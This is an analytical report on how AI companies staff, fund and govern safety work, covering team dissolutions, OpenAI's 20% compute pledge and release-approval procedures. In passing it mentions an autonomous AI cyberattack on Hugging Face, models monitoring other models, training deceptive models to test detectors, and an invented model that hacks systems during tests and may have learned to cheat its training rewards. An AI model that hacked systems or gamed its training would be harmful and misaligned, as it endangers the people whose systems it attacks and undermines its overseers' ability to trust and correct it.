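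OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August because of the model's cyber capabilities, so some part of the company could still act on a warning. It has not said who made that decision. In October, three former employees addressed a letter to the company's Safety Advisory Group as one of the bodies overseeing safety, so that group apparently still existed after the reorganisation.

### Resignations and dismissals in the autumn

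The three former employees were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. The company alleged that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

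Each gave a specific defence. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the letter, the company was still writing its rules for such contacts during that work. Balesni had been negotiating commitments between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, and believed senior executives supported this. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for the access to be removed, but the IT department did not remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Outsiders cannot check these accounts without OpenAI's evidence.

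Whoever is right, the dismissals affected safety work in ways that an organisation chart would not show. Wang had co-led the programme that writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. They asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with safety organisations, since conduct that seemed normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. Their criticism is more believable because they also wrote that employees had until then been able to disagree openly, and that they themselves were proud of the company's work with outside auditors that summer.

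David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the constant sprint between launches left too little room for care and that AI laboratories needed the rigour of nuclear plants. He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

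Leike complained that his field was losing out to products, which a company could fix by giving the team more people and computing power. Robinson blamed the culture, which moving a team to a different manager would do little to change. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. With turnover that fast, few people can remember why a safety rule exists or what the company promised when adopting it. A former employee told a journalist in 2025 that it was hard, even from inside, to find out what OpenAI had promised and who was working on it.

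The disagreements continued into November, when The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* described a "showdown" over safety under the company's president, Greg Brockman. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in February 2026 with public warnings about risk.

### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Two larger companies had already broken up teams of this kind. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, which were written by a separate group, the Office of Responsible AI. The ethics team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people.

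Press reports from 2023 drew on a recording of the meeting at which an executive explained the first cut to the Microsoft team. He told staff that Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He also assured them that the team was evolving and that more of its work would move into the product groups. He may have believed this, but Microsoft dismissed the remaining members five months later.

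Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The team, formed in 2019, worked on problems such as whether algorithms treated different groups of people fairly. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would keep supporting this work across the company. Layoffs and restructuring had already weakened the team, which reportedly had little freedom to act without long negotiations.

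Both teams shrank or lost influence well before they closed, so their closing dates are a poor guide to when the work declined. Unlike Superalignment, they dealt mainly with harms from existing products, but they too depended on the goodwill of managers who were hurrying to release generative AI.

### Which explanation fits best?

Leaders' resignations explain when OpenAI's teams closed in 2024. Superalignment and AGI Readiness ended as soon as the people who ran them resigned, probably because OpenAI had built both teams around those people. Resignations explain the 2026 restructuring less well. Stan describes Heidecke as leaving after it, and Achiam and Scandinaro both stayed at the company in different jobs. The resignations also had causes of their own, which in Leike's case was a dispute about priorities.

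The evidence for product pressure is broader and includes Leike's and Robinson's accounts and the Microsoft recording. In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised, used internal documents to argue that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its original commitment to safety. The documents call for some caution because they included memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who have both since founded competitors. The recording is better evidence because the executive was trying to reassure his audience and had no reason to exaggerate the pressure.

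Product pressure alone cannot explain why OpenAI kept founding safety teams, since Superalignment, Preparedness and Mission Alignment all date from after the launch of ChatGPT, when that pressure was already high. One possibility is that announcing a team takes little effort and helps with recruitment and public trust, while supporting it for years takes staff and computing power that product managers also want. A company in that position would start and close many teams even if nobody intended to mislead.

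Preparing for a stock listing can explain only the 2026 changes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company closed its Sora video app. The shake-up extended far beyond safety. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same period, and one of Axios' sources described the departures as overdue removals of underperforming leaders. A listing could also make a company more careful, because a serious accident would frighten investors.

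Duplicated work is a plausible reason for some of the mergers. Before July 2026, Glaese was head of alignment, but Heidecke's responsibilities also covered model alignment. Mission Alignment's job of explaining the company's purpose must have overlapped with the work of communications and policy staff. This explanation fits Superalignment less well, because OpenAI did not announce another team with a comparable long-term plan when it dissolved that one.

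A company may also merge its safety team into other teams because it sincerely believes the work is done better there. TNW observes that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for that reason. Nothing in the record rules out that OpenAI's managers had the same motive. But OpenAI gave this explanation for Superalignment in 2024 and was merging safety with research again in 2026. If the earlier integration had gone well, the company should be able to point to results, such as problems that engineers fixed sooner because a safety researcher worked with them.

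These causes probably worked together. OpenAI's safety teams depended on a few senior people and had little protection in the company's rules, so when those people left or lost an argument, the remaining managers could easily absorb the team instead of rebuilding it. The Preparedness team, whose work a published framework required, lasted longest. But safety teams may be no more fragile than OpenAI's other teams. The company reorganises constantly, with 12 executives gone in 2026 by August according to Business Insider's count, and nobody has published figures on how long its other teams last.

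### How to tell whether safety work has shrunk

After a company dissolves a safety team, its members may be running the same tests a week later under a different manager. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, but in 2024 it counted at least 400 people working on responsible AI, up from 350. Microsoft may still have lost experienced specialists, but the increase does not suggest that it was abandoning the subject.

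Keeping a safety team does not guarantee that its work gets done either. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power it was promised, although it existed until May 2024. In April 2025, while OpenAI still had its Preparedness team, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days.

Tracking individual tasks through a reorganisation would give better evidence. An investigator could list everything the old team did, such as testing whether each model would help with biological weapons, and find out who does each task now, how many hours they spend on it and how much computing power they use. The tasks most likely to disappear are those that no product manager has asked for, such as research on controlling a superintelligence, which a product group can put off every month without missing a deadline.

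The investigator would also need to know what happened to the old team's unfinished work. If Preparedness had asked for a safeguard in June 2026, somebody should have been responsible for it in August. If a request disappears from the records during a reorganisation, that is a clear loss, even if every employee keeps a job. It is also a clear loss if a decision that used to require a specialist's agreement now needs only a manager's.

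Publications are easier to count but less informative to outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report from October 2026 and a November release of a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, so the company was still producing safety work after the restructuring. The page also lists a cybersecurity product. Some of the work may have begun months earlier under the old managers, so a fall in output would take time to appear there.

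The reports that OpenAI publishes with its models allow a more direct comparison. Readers can check whether those issued after July 2026 cover as many kinds of catastrophic risk as earlier ones, whether testers had the final version of the model, and how many days they had to examine it. They can also check whether each report gives one overall judgement of the model, since that is the part three specialists working separately would be least likely to provide.

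## How much money, computing power and staff does safety research get?

No leading AI company appears to publish an annual figure for what it spends on safety research, so outsiders rely on rough headcounts, accounts from former employees and the occasional number in a company announcement. One estimate from March 2026 put full-time safety staff at about 3.4% of the workforce of four leading companies. In 2023, OpenAI promised safety research 20% of the computing power it had at the time, but all the computing power it had then was soon a small part of its total.

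### The available figures

The 3.4% figure comes from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson called the count "a rough estimate". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises the column, Olson found about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

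That remainder looks low. Google's AI responsibility unit alone had about 90 members in August 2026. If Olson counted them, only about 80 people remain for DeepMind's alignment researchers and all of Anthropic's safety teams. The estimate probably omits people the companies would call safety staff. Mentat objects that the count does not define safety work, so it is hard to tell who was left out.

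The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each safety research team, counting each person once. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai's team mostly builds safeguards for products, such as filters and defences against jailbreaks. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams, and Meta named two.

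Figures for spending are even scarcer. It is unclear whether Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October for its planned stock listing, reports safety spending separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, drew ten main points from a close reading, which include $131 billion of cash on hand and roughly $800 billion of commitments to pay for computing power, but no safety budget. US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs, but not to list safety research separately.

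Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would make commercial sense in a document for investors, some of whom may see a large safety budget as money that could have gone into products. Even a small share could be a large sum, since 1% of $800 billion is $8 billion.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for its safety work. In April 2026, it reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot R&D projects" and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals (Anthropic, 2026). Such goals help outsiders check whether a project has started, but not how many researchers it has.

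In August 2026, OpenAI gave a rare figure for computing power when it introduced a system in which AI models monitor other models during training and testing, which adds about 20% to computing use. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the 20% applies only to the work the system covers. If that work uses 30 of a company's 100 units of computing power, monitoring it takes another 6 units. This extra computing power runs a safeguard rather than research, so it adds nothing to the research budget.

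Some safety costs would not appear in a team's budget. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the company had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power just to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

| Company | Figure | Date and source | What it counts |
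|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 people | March 2026, Olson's estimate, from Mentat | Full-time safety staff, undefined |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | About 170 people between them | Remainder of the same estimate | Full-time safety staff, undefined |
| xAI | Two or three people | Same estimate | Full-time safety staff, undefined |
| Google | About 90 people | August 2026, press reports | AI responsibility unit, since moved out of DeepMind |
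| Microsoft | Over 400 people | 2024, company report | Responsible AI work, over half of them full time |
| Z.ai | "10+" people | 2026, survey by the Future of Life Institute | Technical staff, mainly on product safeguards |
| Meta | No number given | Same survey | Two named teams |
| OpenAI | About 20% extra computing power | August 2026, Constantin | Monitoring, as a share of the work monitored |

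The rows can't be added up or ranked. Microsoft's figure includes part-time contributors across a very large company, while Olson counted only people who work on safety full time.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had secured or how it would spread the 20% over the four years.

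The team's members did not know either. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said that nobody had set out how to calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" computing power, but senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, but one source said the shortage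 had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever did not return to work. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortages had begun before these events. In either case, the team's budget depended heavily on one person's standing with other executives, even though OpenAI had presented the team as vital.

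Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they were not neutral, because they had just lost an argument about resources. But there were several of them, and Jan Leike, the other co-leader, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Two years later, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. The team had about 25 members left when OpenAI dissolved it.

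That summer, U.S. senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to honour the pledge and, if it no longer intended to, what percentage of its computing power was going to safety research. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it would continue to keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. In a social media post reproduced by NDTV, Altman then wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

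The original announcement partly supports this reading. OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute, so the 20% was never the Superalignment team's budget alone. But it had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described that work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI could count those efforts too. His post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily have thought the promise covered 20% of any computing power OpenAI acquired later as well.

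OpenAI does not appear to have made another numerical promise of this kind. In August 2026 it said it was increasing the computing power it uses to understand how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders can't check an increase without knowing the starting figure. The original four-year pledge ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep it as literally worded, though the team that was OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" no longer exists.

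### What a fixed amount is worth in a growing company

The amount of computing power a company must give safety research can depend heavily on how its pledge is worded, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity in the year it makes a 20% pledge, and its capacity then triples every year. The table compares three ways to keep the pledge.

| Year | Capacity | 20 units spread over four years | 20 units every year | 20% of each year's capacity |
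|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 20 | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 20 | 540 |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 | 80 | 800 |
| Share of total | | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

A team that gets 20 units a year has a fifth of the company's capacity in the first year, but only about 0.7% by the fourth. Over the four years it receives 80 units, a tenth of what it would have received if the company had promised 20% of each year's capacity.

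The fixed amount is less of a problem for research that can be done on small models. But a team studying the company's newest model needs more chips as the models grow. If the newest model takes 27 times as much computing power to train in year four as in year one, 20 units allow far fewer experiments on it.

A company can also keep a fixed pledge by delivering most of it late, when the same amount is a smaller share of its capacity. If it gave the team 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years, it would still owe about 15 units in the fourth, less than 0.6% of that year's capacity. Delivering them would fulfil the pledge, but the team would have spent three years unable to run large experiments while the company trained ever stronger models. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI's pledge might have meant a schedule like this. The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% would fit such a schedule,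 but it would also fit a company that never intended to give the team more.

A company may have good reasons to promise a fixed amount. In 2023 OpenAI could not have known how much capacity it would have in 2027, or how much of it customers would need. The announcement also included the words "secured to date". But most people remember a percentage better than its base, and OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by stating the amount in chips or dollars.

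### How companies share out chips and staff

An annual budget typically sets how many people a company can hire and how much computing power it expects to have. Managers then divide the chips among teams and hold some back for unexpected requests. OpenAI divided its chips every quarter in 2023 and 2024. A safety team may get older chips, which are slower and may not be able to run the newest models.

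Suppose researchers studying Heron, the invented model from earlier, suspect that its training rewards cheating. They ask for 500 chips for two weeks to find out. A product team wants the same chips to make Heron faster for a customer who has signed a contract. The product manager can support the request with a sum of money and a date. The safety researchers can't say what their experiment is worth until they have run it, and if it finds nothing, it may look like a waste. A manager who judges each request by its immediate value could refuse the safety team every time without deciding to neglect safety.

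With a reserved allocation of chips, the safety team doesn't have to argue for computing power each time it needs some. But the chips may sit idle when the team has no experiment ready, or the team may run weak experiments to use up its share. A company could let other teams borrow unused chips, provided the safety team can get them back quickly.

Safety teams may also compete with sales and engineering for new positions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, analysed job adverts and found that sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic within a year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The number of safety jobs may still have grown, since both companies were expanding quickly.

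AI agents have made the line between staff and computing power less clear. An agent can write the code for an experiment, run it and summarise the results, so a researcher with a large budget for agents may be able to do work that used to take a group. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI listed a project called Automating Alignment.

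If AI agents do much of the research, headcount is a less useful measure of a team's capacity. Twenty people with a generous agent budget may run more experiments than a hundred without one, although people still have to check the results. Priorities also become easier to change. Hiring fifty alignment researchers takes months, but a manager can move agents to alignment work in an afternoon, and back to product work just as fast. A company that plans to increase its safety research once agents are better is relying on its managers to assign agents to that research when rivals are close and every chip could be used for other work.

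### Research that also improves products

Safety research can also help Anthropic win customers, according to a Fortune profile of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Businesses want models that follow instructions and whose mistakes they can understand, and alignment research and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) can help provide both. The Future of Life Institute's survey therefore asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as filters, from forward-looking research, such as training a deceptive model to study it.

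A practical test is whether the company would pay for the work even if it weren't concerned about catastrophic risk. The table shows the results of this test for an invented company with 2,000 employees.

| Kind of work | Examples | Would the company do it for commercial reasons alone? | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Blocking jailbreaks; training a chatbot to follow instructions | Mostly | 120 |
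| Dual-purpose research | Interpretability; monitors for AI agents | Partly | 60 |
| Long-term safety research | Training deceptive models to test detectors; controlling AI more capable than people | Hardly at all | 20 |

This company could truthfully report that 10% of its staff work on safety. A critic who counted only long-term research would get 1%, or 4% if they also included the dual-purpose work. Estimates for a real company could likewise differ tenfold solely because people define safety work differently.

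Some projects would be hard to classify. A dangerous-capability evaluation doesn't improve the model, but a company that has to publish test results before a launch will pay for it anyway. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons reduces a catastrophic risk and also protects the company's reputation. A project can also change category, for example if customers start asking for a monitor that researchers built to study sabotage.

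Dual-purpose work may be just as valuable for safety, and managers are less likely to cut it. They will probably keep funding a detector that customers pay for, even in a bad quarter. Long-term research lacks that protection, so its share is a better measure of how much a company will spend on safety without a quick return. After Leike's resignation, Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that put much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical work for future ones. A change like that can reduce long-term research without changing a company's total safety spending.

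Publications are another possible measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a program to go through everything on OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs and in DeepMind's index of publications. This method applies one definition of safety research to all three companies, which headcounts rarely do. But it can count a short blog post as much as a year-long experiment, and it misses unpublished work, such as most of the DeepMind alignment team's work on mitigations.

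### Grants, fellowships and the OpenAI Foundation

Companies also pay for safety research by outsiders. In November 2026 OpenAI announced $2 million for a scientific network developing tools to measure how AI affects children (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). That is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the Foundation had initially committed $25 billion, shared between health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year, with AI resilience as a core focus. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the Foundation to lead its AI resilience work, which includes independent testing of models, industry standards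 and basic safety research.

The $25 billion is for both health and resilience, and OpenAI did not say how much would go to each. Resilience is also broader than research on making models safe, so the total can't be treated as a safety budget. The money pays for work outside the company, so it gives OpenAI's own safety teams no extra chips, but even a small part of it would be a lot of money for outside researchers.

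Such grants can support work that internal teams would struggle to do. A university group can keep studying a problem after a company reorganises, and its members don't need a manager's approval to publish. But when a few AI companies and their foundations provide much of a field's money, a researcher who hopes for another grant may choose to measure a harm that the funding company already acknowledges instead of investigating whether its managers ignored a warning. The researcher may do this without being asked, or even without noticing.

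Under the terms of OpenAI's grant for research on children, research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). These terms protect a study once it is under way, but they don't settle who picks the questions or whether a team that publishes something embarrassing will get another grant.

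Fellowships, which pay researchers to work on safety for a few months, can create a more personal dependence on the company funding them. Fellows often work with mentors from the company and may hope for a job there. Many also need access to its models, which can matter more to them than the money.

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so research that led to stricter regulation or slower releases could reduce the value of the Foundation's own assets. This doesn't mean its grants are biased, and there is little direct evidence of how company money has affected AI safety research. The Foundation could reduce the risk of bias by letting an outside panel choose projects and funding teams for several years at a time. Guaranteeing researchers access to OpenAI's models would also help, as long as OpenAI could not withdraw it because of a finding.

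### What companies would have to disclose

For outsiders to check a promise like OpenAI's, a company would have to publish the total computing power from which the percentage is calculated. If the number of chips is a trade secret, an auditor could confirm the total privately and publish only the percentage that safety research received. The company would also have to set a yearly minimum, so that it could not delay providing nearly all of the promised computing power until the last year.

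An old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, so the company should convert hours on both to a common unit before adding them up. It should report computing power for research separately from computing power for monitoring and filters, because the latter will grow with the number of customers even if research does not.

The Future of Life Institute has already written most of the question about staff. Companies could report full-time technical staff by primary team, with product safety, dual-purpose and long-term research listed separately. They would also need to report their total number of technical employees, because a safety team that doubles while the company triples becomes a smaller share of it. They should report spending on AI agents alongside the headcount.

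Totals would still have missed part of what Kahn's sources described. Superalignment's members knew their requests were being turned down while the team was well below its promised share, but outsiders found out only after the team had closed. A log of requests would have shown the problem within a quarter. It should record how much each team asked for, how much it received, how long it waited and who refused. If safety teams wait much longer than product teams for similar amounts, someone with authority over budgets should have to explain why.

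Companies have reasons not to publish all of this, since rivals could infer what a company is working on from the number of chips behind a project. They could still give the full record to their boards and auditors. Anthropic could also give it to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework and oversees resources for that work. Companies that have signed the European code have promised that their management bodies will oversee how these resources are allocated, so they should already be collecting much of this information.

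## Who can delay or stop a model, and who can overrule them?

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes management's final decision on whether a dangerous model goes ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with one colleague. Google gives it to internal councils and does not name a person. Above management, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Neither body is known to have stopped a model that management wanted to release. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

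### Approval at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers every model the company sells to the public, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than the models in earlier reports. In it, the company assesses the overall danger and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger.

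Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for plans to train or release models. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees who elect most of the directors.

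The board and the LTBT normally learn of a decision after the CEO and RSO have made it. The board and the LTBT must both approve the report beforehand only if comparison with other developers plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. If a new model would help people make weapons, but three rivals already sold models that helped just as much, Anthropic could argue, perhaps correctly, that its own model adds little danger. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, the total danger keeps growing, so it makes sense to demand a second opinion. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role, and the CEO and RSO finish the report.

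Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Between reports, the RSO approves "relevant" decisions about development and deployment, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy. The CEO and RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT, which cannot veto them. Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

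### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. The company committed to pausing if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but it now presents some stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to keep a hostile state's spies from stealing model weights.

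Anthropic explained that the capability levels were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and the company doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. It could have defined those standards loosely enough to pass, but it thought that would defeat their purpose. Its main argument was that if a careful developer stops, its careless competitors will continue.

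Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 warning applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The warning was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct those readers.

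They also defend part of the change. The old policy required the company to stop once it declared a threshold crossed, which gave it a reason not to declare one. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would have broken. But they think a pause would have sent a stronger signal than a published report can, because a company that stops selling something gets more attention than one that describes a risk and carries on.

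The critics' most practical objection is that Anthropic could have promised more without slowing down. It could have required board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability, or guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Concern about competition does not rule this out, because a board vote takes days and gives rivals little advantage.

Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their precautions before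 going ahead.

Neither commitment applies if a single careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worries Anthropic most and is probably the most likely. Anthropic could then pause but would not have to. After readers asked, it clarified in April 2026 that it was free to pause, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus that it will not slow down on its own.

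### Approval at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to go ahead and accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

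OpenAI's rules require safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a model rated Critical for cyberattacks, so it promised to halt further development until it had. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and stayed more careful than that developer. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so some of these details may have changed.

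The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could be dangerous. Evaluators run early-warning tests with an alert threshold set below the critical level, to leave time to prepare. If a model reaches the critical level, its developers write a safety case, and an internal governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. Earlier that year Google had named three councils that might do such reviews, two at DeepMind and one in trust and safety. It did not specify which would prevail if they disagreed, or whether a senior executive could overrule them. Google also wrote in 2025 that its adoption of these rules might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

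All three companies have kept the option to do less if their competitors do. Anthropic has attracted most of the criticism, partly because its original promise sounded the firmest.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose that Heron, the invented model, finds unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems during a test and breaks into the systems without help. The evaluators repeat the test and get the same result. The company plans to release Heron the following month.

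| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold in the safety framework | None | High and Critical | One critical level, with an earlier alert |
| Who advises | Internal specialists | Safety Advisory Group | Evaluators and the model's developers |
| Who decides | CEO and RSO | CEO or a person he designates | An internal council |
| Must development stop? | No | Yes, if OpenAI rates Heron Critical and has no adequate safeguards | Not automatically |
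| Who can step in | The board | The board and the Foundation's safety committee | Google's senior management |

At OpenAI, the argument would be about Heron's rating. If the Safety Advisory Group considers the model Critical, development should stop, and the chief executive could continue only by openly rejecting that advice. If the group settles on High, engineers can keep training while colleagues build the safeguards. A lot of money could depend on a technical judgement, such as whether the systems in the test were hardened enough to support a Critical rating.

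At Google, Heron's developers would write a safety case, perhaps arguing that filters and customer checks will stop attackers from using its hacking skills. The council could reject the case and delay the release. Meanwhile, Google's engineers might already be using Heron. In September 2025 the company extended its safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, but not of models that are good at hacking.

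Anthropic's procedure would be the least predictable, because its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that the old policy listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and that version 3.0 removed even that without explanation. Anthropic would still be unlikely to ignore Heron's hacking ability, since it already limits Mythos to vetted users and has a separate compliance framework for legal duties such as those in California's SB 53. The RSO could also refuse to approve the release. But an employee who thought the company was making a mistake could not argue that Heron's hacking ability had crossed a threshold in the policy.

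### How OpenAI slowed Astra

OpenAI faced a real case resembling Heron's in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and was pausing work and slowing the model down.

OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August. It used the time to tighten and test its research environments, and smaller runs and evaluations continued while its largest run stayed on hold. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gives two separate causes, the test results for Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) put the attack in its headline. Almost any company would stop to review its procedures after an accident like that, but a safety framework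 is supposed to make a company stop because of a test result, before anything has gone wrong.

OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Under the 2025 framework, Altman or someone he had designated would have made it after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who led that group in 2025, had left the company in July. It is unclear whether the board's committee took part.

It is also unclear how closely OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required a halt for a Critical model without adequate safeguards, and the company slowed Astra without declaring it Critical. Perhaps it acted early on a suspicion, as a cautious company should, or managers may have preferred wording that let some of the work continue. An outsider can't tell which without the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

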